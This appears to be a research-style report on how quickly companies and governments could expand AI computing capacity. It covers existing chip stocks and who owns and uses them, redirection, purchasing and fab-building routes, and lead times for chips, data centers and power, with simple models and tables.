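# How fast a government or company could expand its computing capacity, and why it matters for AI strategy

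## What computing capacity is, and why the speed of adding to it is a strategic question

Computing capacity for artificial intelligence, or compute for short, consists of specialised chips in data centers with power and cooling. Developers use it to build AI models and to run them for customers. It is also their largest expense. Chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 percent of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. The heads of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

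Expansion speed is how much usable compute a company or government can add in a given time, whether by redirecting, buying or building it. It matters because developers and states compete, and a lead in compute is worth less the faster others can erase it.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the main designers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022.

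A buyer of AI chips cannot install them in just any server room, because they need unusual amounts of power and cooling. Operators pack the chips tightly into cabinets so that they can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia cabinet a little over two metres tall holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips.

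Electricity is the larger problem. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and Epoch AI multiplies the chips' draw by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need roughly as much power as the city of Seattle. Chips sit in warehouses until their site has enough electricity to run them, and this delay is called the site's time to power. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that grid connections are so slow that many developers, mostly in the United States, now plan to generate their own electricity from gas on site.

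### What developers do with compute

Developers use their compute to train models, to run experiments on how to train better ones, and to serve users, which the field calls inference. The training run that produces a released model is a small part of the cost of development, though outsiders tend to think it is the bulk. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute budget in 2024, or some $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

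A follower who can see what worked for the leader should be able to skip many of the experiments, and so match the leader's model with less compute than the leader used to develop it. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

All three uses draw on the same chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how regulators might pace AI development, starts from this competition and includes safety research as another use. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company with that split could nearly double its compute for research and training without adding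 chips if it stopped serving users.

### How to count it

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. The two are easy to confuse. The time a training run takes follows from dividing one by the other:

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × utilisation)

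Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100's peak speed is just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about six and a half months for a run of that size. A million would need less than three weeks if the work divided perfectly among them, but in practice it would not.

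Chips differ in speed, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than in number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100e as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, and multiplies this by the number of chips to get the total. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The measure is based on 8-bit operations because the major developers now use them widely, both for training and for serving users.

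The measure is based on chips' specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the institute's findings, estimated that 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold over the past year, while capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold. A count in H100e is therefore a reasonable guide to who has more computing capacity, but a poorer one to how many agents they could run.

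### Why more of it helps

More compute tends to give more capable AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute was associated with a 0.79 increase in the log-odds of the score, enough to lift a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the performance of the best model early in the period and 88 percent for the best one at the end. Between those two models, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while better techniques shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. The relation is much looser away from the frontier. Compute explains only about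 a third of the variation across all 809 models, and the amount that major developers needed to reach one modest fixed score fell 50-fold. These are correlations on one exam, and the data stop in March 2025, though a similar analysis of a hard mathematics test attributed about three quarters of frontier performance to compute. The evidence suggests that an actor can match an old model with little compute and good technique, but is unlikely to lead without a great deal of compute.

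Compute is also harder to acquire than data, algorithms and trained models, which people can copy at almost no cost. A latecomer might learn a rival's methods quickly but would still have to wait for the hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are a better target for policy than the other ingredients of AI because outsiders can detect large installations, suppliers can refuse to sell, the hardware can be counted, and a handful of firms control its production.

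### Three routes to more compute

An actor that wants more compute can redirect chips that already exist, buy a larger share of current output, or build new factories.

Redirecting existing chips is the fastest way to expand capacity, since they already have power and cooling. A company can move its own chips from serving customers to research, or an owner can give other users access to them. SpaceX, which now runs the data centers behind Grok, has begun renting part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. AI companies often use hardware they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. An actor's redirectable share is the part of the world's computing stock that it could turn to its own AI project within weeks. For a company, that share depends mainly on what it owns and what its contracts allow, and for a government it may depend on law.

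Buying takes longer and costs more, and it leaves fewer chips for other buyers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Most of that is for renting, which has a similar effect because cloud companies buy chips to meet the demand.

Building new factories is the only way to expand computing capacity that increases world chip output, but it is also the slowest. TSMC depends on three makers of high-speed memory and on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for its most advanced machines, so output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these companies can expand. A government that paid only for a chip factory might just move the shortage to memory.

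### A simple model

A short formula puts the routes together:

usable capacity after T years = aS + the smaller of [qFT + N(T − L)] and [room in newly powered sites]

The term N(T − L) counts only once T exceeds L. The numbers in the table are invented and round.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Stock: all the compute that exists at the start | 10 million H100e |
| a | Redirectable share of that stock | 0.1 |
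| F | Yearly world output of chips | 12 million H100e |
| q | Share of that output the actor buys | 0.25 |
| N | Yearly output of the actor's new factories | 2 million H100e |
| L | Lead time of those factories | 3 years |

The actor redirects 1 million H100e immediately and buys 3 million a year, so after one year it has 4 million. After four years it has 15 million: the original 1 million, 12 million from purchases, and 2 million from its factories, which have been running for one year.

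Now suppose that new sites can power only 1 million H100e of new chips in the first year. The actor then ends the year with 2 million H100e running, half as many as without the limit, and another 2 million in storage. The limit does not affect the redirected 1 million H100e, which already have electricity. OpenAI ran about 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that efficiency, another 1 million would need about 1.1 gigawatts, close to the Abilene site's full planned capacity.

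The example also shows when each term matters. Redirection adds as much capacity on the first day as four months of buying. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.5, as a government with emergency powers might hope to do, adds 4 million immediately, as much as sixteen months of purchases. The factories contribute nothing for three years, however large they are.

The example holds F constant, but Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If F started at 12 million and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, an actor buying 25 percent of F would add about 125 million H100e over four years instead of 12 million. Its share of the world total would be about 25 percent in both cases, because everyone else's purchases would grow too.

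The value of waiting depends on the goal. Growth in compute helps an actor aiming for a fixed level of capability. In Gan's scenario, where compute quadruples every year, a lab that would have needed half its compute to follow a research path needs only one eighth if it starts a year later. An actor trying to catch a leader that keeps advancing does not get this advantage.

The formula leaves out chips that wear out and how much an actor can get out of the hardware it already has. It also treats chips scattered over many sites as equal to chips in one place, although long links between sites add points of failure to a training run. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for only about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, and that better chips and longer runs account for the rest.

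### What turns on the answer

Researchers were listing questions about hardware and AI strategy by the mid-2010s. Naik (2014), in notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, asked how quickly the world could expand its computing capacity if demand rose. He thought it could do so fairly quickly, because the semiconductor industry had tended to catch up within six months even when orders ran 40 percent ahead of sales. His data came from a time when personal computers held most general-purpose capacity, and six months looks optimistic for AI chips today. Other early lists include two from the forecasting group AI Impacts. *Research topic* is a set of projects on whether hardware or software drives progress, and *Possible Empirical Investigations* proposes comparing the field's spending on hardware with its spending on researchers.

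Four strategic questions depend on how fast computing capacity can expand. Whether a latecomer can catch up depends on how much compute it can redirect and buy while the leader is also adding. How suddenly AI could change depends on how much compute someone could apply to a new method within weeks. Epoch AI observed in an analysis of GPT-5 that infrastructure had kept growing while training runs had not, which leaves room for a jump. A large reserve of compute that exists before the software to exploit it is called a hardware overhang. Which companies and states hold the advantage depends on who controls the scarce input, which may be money, legal authority, factories or electricity. Whether agreements to hold back can last depends on how long the others would need to overtake a party that kept its word. Gan, following the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, puts this at about a year.

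## How much computing capacity exists, and who could redirect it

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and about 16 million of that was running in data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

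The stock has roughly doubled since then. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and quarterly shipments have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, they shipped almost 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the stock to about 42 million by the end of September. Li uses the same sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 also gives about 42 million. The latest figures for who owns the chips and who uses them are for the end of 2025.

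### Where the numbers come from

Chip companies rarely say how many chips they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. Nvidia reported $111 billion in compute revenue for the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI splits such totals among chip types, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales, and then divides each chip type's revenue by an estimated price per chip. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300 chips at $43,000 each, for about $23 billion. One B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so these chips added almost 1.4 million H100e.

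The estimate for Google's TPUs starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a guess at Broadcom's profit margin. The estimates for Amazon and Huawei require more guesswork. In most of the resulting 90 percent intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

Past corrections show how wrong the estimates can be. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36 percent. Because each Trainium2 is slower than an H100, the Trainium2 correction removed only about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 percent of the world total. Such errors can badly distort a comparison between two companies but affect the world total much less.

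The count leaves out chips from smaller designers. It also still includes retired chips, but Epoch AI considers this a small error because most of the stock is so new.

The uncertainty about how many chips are running is larger than the errors in the sales figures, and it matters more here because only running chips can be redirected within weeks. The figure of 16 million assumes that a chip starts work one quarter after its sale. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But delays can affect the whole industry at once, as in early 2025, when overheating cabinets held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months.

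### Owners and users

Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. These shares don't always show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have almost none by this measure.

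A separate dataset, first released in September 2026, contains estimates of how much compute five frontier developers use for research, training and serving users. The table gives its current figures, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The last two columns divide the world's running stock by each developer's compute, which shows how many times more compute the developer would have if it absorbed the rest of the stock.

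| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Growth if 16 million were running | Growth if 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9 times | 7 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10 times | 8 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 13 times | 10 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16 times | 12 times |
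| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 25 times | 19 times |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.6 million H100e. All five developers together used about 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the running stock if the stock was 16 million and about half if it was 12 million. No one has a full breakdown of the rest, but some of it probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run openly released models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

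Absorbing every other AI chip in the world would have increased OpenAI's compute ninefold, if the chips were as useful to it as those it already had. That would have put OpenAI about nineteen months ahead of its growth trend, since its compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

The room for such a jump is also shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. There would then be little compute left for either company to absorb, apart from the other's.

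### What limits redirection

Contracts are the first obstacle to redirecting computing capacity. OpenAI rents most of its compute on long leases, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes five years as typical. During a lease, the cloud company cannot give the chips to its own lab without breaking the contract, and a rival can get them only if the tenant gives them up. A company that signs a new lease often has to wait for the cloud company to install the chips. Meta agreed in 2025 to rent compute from CoreWeave for about $2.3 billion a year, but in early 2026 it was paying at most a third of that rate because CoreWeave was still bringing the capacity online.

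Capacity sometimes changes hands faster. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center near Memphis, about 280,000 H100e, and part of the neighboring Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone was equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 on the multi-year leases it signed in 2025. Market rental prices have risen by around 30 percent since then, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Buyers seem willing to pay a large premium for chips they can get soon. Both deals also depended on SpaceX being willing to take compute away from its own lab.

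Most chips already have paying users. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business. Roughly half of Meta's AI compute runs recommendation systems, which support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. There is also little sign of spare capacity. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

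Based on the rental prices above, a company that redirected one million H100e would give up roughly $1 billion a month in revenue at Meta's prices, or $3.3 billion at Google's. The loss could be greater if the company switched off profitable advertising systems or permanently lost cloud customers. A hyperscaler could still bear such losses for some months if it thought a decisive lead was at stake.

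Location limits some kinds of work more than others. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana was among the largest in the world at the end of 2025, with about 470,000 H100e, but it held only 3 percent of the running stock. An actor that took over the whole stock would have the equivalent of 34 such campuses, spread over far more sites, most of them smaller. Spreading a single training run over all of them would be difficult. But Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Experiments, synthetic data production and work by AI agents divide more easily into separate jobs. An actor with scattered chips could run those jobs at smaller sites and keep its best campus free for the largest training run.

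The chips also differ. Nvidia's account for over 60 percent of total compute, and most of the rest comes from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Adapting software written for one family to run well on another could take longer than getting access to the hardware. Anthropic already uses all three, so a lab can learn to do this, but a lab that has only used one would lose time. Some chips are poor choices for large training runs whatever the software. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, which it slowed down to satisfy US export rules, and together they amount to only 0.22 million H100e. Counting in H100e gives slow chips little weight, but it doesn't account for the fast links between chips that training requires, which hardware installed to answer chatbot queries may lack.

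### A hyperscaler, a lab that rents, and a government

Google illustrates how much compute a hyperscaler could redirect to its own lab. It had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used roughly 46 percent of them. If Google took compute away from search, advertising and its other internal products, DeepMind could gain about 0.7 million H100e without Google breaking any leases, which would bring it to almost one and a half times its original capacity. Taking back the chips that serve outside cloud customers would add another 1.1 million and bring DeepMind to a little over twice its original capacity. One of those customers is Anthropic, so this would also weaken a rival. DeepMind's current share is very uncertain and could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. If it is two thirds, even the whole fleet would give DeepMind only one and a half times its original capacity.

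Meta had no cloud customers to consider. It was running about 1.7 million H100e of its own chips, and its lab used around half of them. Giving the lab the rest would have multiplied its computing capacity by about 1.8, but would have taken chips away from the recommendation systems that bring in most of the company's money.

OpenAI has no parent company with a larger fleet to draw on. It can move chips from serving users to research, which would have given its researchers almost 0.9 million H100e more at the end of 2025, but this doesn't increase its total computing capacity. OpenAI probably can't reassign the hardware Microsoft owns and uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Anthropic had less to gain from moving chips to research, since most of its compute spending in 2025 already went to research and training. To get more computing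 capacity than its existing leases provide, a lab that rents has to outbid other customers or wait for new chips.

A government starts with very little computing capacity of its own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. In 2019, the most powerful was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had more than 50 times Summit's performance. Over the same period, companies' share of total performance rose from 40 to 80 percent, and the share of governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The performance of the leading public systems still grew 1.9-fold a year, but that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold.

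Governments probably own less than 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of that capacity, and Pilz and colleagues say that Google hardly publicises its TPU systems. Public laboratories tend to announce their machines, so the missing systems are more likely to belong to companies. Universities also own part of the public share, which is divided among many countries. Any one government can therefore redirect only a small share through ownership, and it would have to get the rest from companies by contract or by law.

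### How many months of output the stock is worth

How much time an actor saves by taking over existing chips depends on how fast the stock grows. If the stock today is S and it doubles every D months, then after t months it is

stock after t months = S × 2^(t/D)

Suppose the world's stock of compute starts at S and doubles in D months. The world then produces S of new compute in that time, so seizing the entire starting stock would provide as much compute as D months of world output.

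The best-known figure for the doubling time, D, is seven months, with a 90 percent interval of six to eight months. Epoch AI obtained it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 to late 2025, which grew 3.3-fold a year. That period includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that growth since 2024 has been slower, at 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months.

Both trends describe sales, and the stock can grow at a different rate for a while, so the result needs a direct check. The stock was 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. On the 2.5-fold trend, chipmakers sold about 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the next three quarters, so their total sales passed 20 million after about eight and a half months. The same calculation from September 2026, with a stock of 42 million, gives almost nine months. The stock therefore equals about nine months of world output at late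 2026 rates, rather than seven.

No actor buys the whole of world output, though. Suppose an actor could either redirect a share a of the stock today or buy a share q of all new chips. The time it would need to buy as much as it could redirect is

months of buying = D × log₂(1 + a/q)

An actor that buys a quarter of the world's chip output, about Google's share, would take 21 months to buy as much computing capacity as now exists, if world capacity doubles every nine months. The table shows how this time changes with the growth rate. Its last column assumes that one actor seizes all existing capacity and others buy all the new chips.

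| Doubling time of the stock | New compute made in one year, relative to the stock | Months of buying a quarter of output to match the whole stock | Seizer's share of world compute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.3 times | 16 | 30% |
| 9 months | 1.5 times | 21 | 40% |
| 24 months | 0.4 times | 56 | 71% |

If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the existing stock of computing capacity would become far more valuable, because the world would need two years to produce that much again. An actor that seized all of it would still hold 71 percent of the world's compute a year later, compared with 40 percent at today's pace of growth.

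More realistic cases follow the same pattern. If Google had given DeepMind every other chip it was running at the end of 2025, it would have redirected about 12 percent of the world's running stock. For a company that buys a quarter of world output, that equals about five months of purchases if the stock doubles every nine months, and thirteen months if it doubles every two years. Redirection on that scale would help in a close race today, but could not make up for being a year behind.

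The stock would save even less time for an actor that wants to run AI agents, because Li estimates that this work grows 4.6-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months.

It is hard to tell whether growth is already slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Single quarters don't reliably show the trend. For example, Google's suppliers shipped about 1 million H100e of TPUs in the second quarter of 2026, hardly more than at the end of 2025, and then 2 million in the third.

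Money is a better reason to expect a slowdown. In June 2026, capital spending by the five hyperscalers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They can borrow to spend more, but not at this rate forever. Even if output only stopped growing, producing as much capacity as already exists would take longer. If output held at the level projected for the third quarter of 2026, about 36 million H100e a year, the stock would reach 72 million within ten months, and producing another 72 million would take two years.

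## How long it takes to make chips, build data centers and supply them with power

World computing capacity can keep growing at its recent pace only if factories make more chips and data centers have the space and electricity to run them. Chips, data centers and power supplies each have their own lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and having it in operation. Buyers can shorten some lead times by paying more or ordering early, but a new chip factory takes years to build no matter how much they pay.

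### Chips, packaging and memory

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits onto silicon wafers layer by layer over several months. In 2026, Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, and TSMC can't make enough N3 wafers for them. Chiam, Xie and Wang explained in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that TSMC has run short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold its machines, and can't install more machines until it finishes new buildings. In March 2026, they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two more years.

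A fab takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. TSMC is adding three fabs for its N3 process, with volume production due in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. A new generation of process technology now takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*. A newcomer without a working process would need at least that long.

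Existing fabs can raise their output a little. TSMC is converting machines from its older 5-nanometre process and moving some production steps to other sites, and Chiam and colleagues expect its N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in late 2026. TSMC's finance chief said he expected no equipment bottleneck because the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance. That is reassuring about planned growth, but it is little evidence of what would happen if orders suddenly doubled.

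The next step is advanced packaging, in which a plant mounts the processor and stacks of high-speed memory on a shared base. t.media reports that demand for TSMC's version, CoWoS, is growing by about 80 percent a year and that TSMC is rushing to triple its capacity. Packaging delayed AI chips earlier in the boom. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered it tight but easing, partly because Intel and two specialist packaging firms can do similar work.

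The supply of memory is getting tighter. High-speed memory takes up about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Nvidia's Rubin chips carry 50 percent more of it than the first Blackwell chips. Memory makers lack cleanroom space too. Until they finish new buildings, their main way to make more high-speed memory is to make less memory for phones and computers.

Manufacturers then assemble the chips into servers and cabinets, which operators install and test. This is the quickest stage, as CoreWeave's installation times showed.

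### Sites, buildings and electricity

Going from buying land to a finished data center can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Construction is a small part of that, typically 12 to 18 months according to the energy data firm Currence, cited in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). Hyperscalers avoid much of the wait before construction by holding land in many places and working on permits for several sites at once.

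After the roof is on, builders still have to fit out the interior, install the cabinets and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this when it estimates opening dates, and longer if satellite images show no cooling or power equipment by then. Cooling was one cause of delay at a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 the developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up quickly, but in mid-December workers were still installing chillers for the second half. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which they consider very fast.

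Getting power usually takes longest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates that a large American project takes 30 months from approval to first operation if it waits for a grid connection, and 18 months if it generates its own power. The study started from Epoch AI's records of 20 US sites, which averaged 25 and 13 months, and lengthened both figures because grid queues have grown and the records may over-represent unusually fast projects. Reaching a full 100 megawatts takes about another year.

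On-site power usually means gas turbines or engines. It costs more than grid power in most markets, and most operators see it as temporary until they get a grid connection. The equipment is also in short supply. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028.

| Stage | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New chip factory | 2–3 years | TechSoda |
| New process and the factories for it | 5–7 years | TSMC |
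| Advanced packaging | Tight but easing in March 2026 | Chiam and colleagues |
| High-speed memory | Short; large increases need new cleanrooms | Chiam and colleagues |
| Server installation | Weeks to 3 months (2025) | CoreWeave |
| Data center construction | 12–18 months | Currence, in Patrizio |
| Fit-out after the roof is finished | About 5 months | Epoch AI |
| Most critical cooling and electrical equipment | More than 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
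| Large transformers, North America | Over 2 years on average, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| US grid connection | 1–3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large gas turbines | 2–3 years or more | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Fuel cells | 3–4 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

### The slowest chain sets the date

Many of these stages can run in parallel. Hyperscalers order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, and the chips normally arrive near the end of construction. Other steps have to wait their turn. A data center needs a roof before its fit-out, and a gas plant needs a pipeline. What remains is three chains that run side by side:

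months to first operation = the longest of [building], [power] and [chips]

Suppose a developer already has land and permits for a 100-megawatt site in the United States. The shell takes 10 months and the fit-out 5. The chips it has reserved arrive after 9 months (an invented figure) and take 3 months to install. For power, the table uses Carnegie's figures of 30 months for the grid and 18 for gas turbines. The last row covers the case where the chips have to come from a fab that does not exist yet. The fab takes 30 months to build, the first chips take 6 months to make and package, and installing them takes 3.

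| Case | Building | Power | Chips | First operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | 15 months | 30 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| Gas turbines on site | 15 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Fuel cells, with gas already at the site | 15 | 4 | 12 | 15 |
| Gas turbines, chips from a new fab | 15 | 18 | 39 | 39 |

Switching from the grid to turbines saves a year. Fuel cells arrive 14 months sooner than turbines but bring the opening forward by only 3 months, because the building isn't ready. Paying the builders to work twice as fast wouldn't help in either of the first two cases. In the last case, neither faster construction nor faster power would help.

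A project finishes on time only if its chips, data center and power are all ready on time. If each has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, and the chances are independent, the project has a 51 percent chance.

Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico shows that removing one source of delay may not be enough. The project was to run on gas turbines, but the state's review of their emissions took so long that Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. Fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline to deliver it had not been built. The state had refused the pipeline a route across public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice to protect itself financially. Money alone did not clear this obstacle, though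 a government with emergency powers might have.

### One buyer and all buyers

A company can often move up a queue by paying more, but then another buyer waits longer. Makers of electrical equipment, some of which have orders for the next three to four years, give places in the queue to buyers who pay part of the price up front, and buyers with less cash lose theirs. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard of deposits of 10 to 15 percent for on-site power systems.

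A simple model shows how far outbidding can go. Suppose chip output is fixed, chips go to whoever pays most, and other buyers keep their budgets unchanged. If buyers who hold a share b of the market multiply their spending by m, their supply of chips grows by

growth in chips = m ÷ (1 + b(m − 1))

When the supply of chips is fixed, a company with 10 percent of the market that doubles its spending gets 1.8 times as many chips. Prices rise by 10 percent, and other buyers get 9 percent fewer chips if their spending stays the same. A company with 25 percent of the market that doubles its spending gets only 1.6 times as many chips and raises prices by 25 percent. If every buyer doubles its spending, prices double and nobody gets more chips.

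Real markets are less extreme, because output grows, long contracts fix some prices, and TSMC decides which customers get its wafers instead of auctioning them. But AI companies have been expanding partly at the expense of other buyers. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20 percent from the previous quarter, while its smartphone revenue fell 4 percent. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60 percent of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

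That shift can't go on for long. Raising AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers from 60 to 86 percent gives it about 43 percent more wafers even if N3 output stays flat. Taking the rest would add only another 16 percent. After that, growth has to come from new fabs, newer processes or better chips. Chiam and colleagues also calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips, if memory and packaging were available. That is about 3.4 million H100e, or five weeks of world output at the rate projected for the third quarter of 2026.

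The shortage has pushed up prices throughout the chain. On-demand rental prices were rising in March 2026 even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, which were then almost two generations old. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that its makers earn about as much from it as from high-speed memory, so AI companies will probably have to pay more for extra high-speed memory in 2027. Phone makers also face higher costs, and Chiam and colleagues expect them to sell fewer phones as a result. TSMC's gross margin reached 67.7 percent, but the company attributes that mainly to lower costs and fuller factories, so it is weak evidence of higher prices.

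When everyone is buying, spending is therefore a poor measure of how fast computing capacity is growing, because part of each budget increase goes to higher prices rather than more compute.

### Colossus and the record for speed

The best-known case of fast construction is Colossus, xAI's first large data center in Memphis. xAI claimed to have built it in 122 days and then doubled it to 200,000 chips within weeks (Wiesner, O'Neill et al., *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, 2025).

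xAI saved time on the building and the power. It converted an existing warehouse, so it had no shell to build. It also brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. About 240 megawatts of them came from a single rental company, Solaris, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, which is one reason Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the project unrepresentative.

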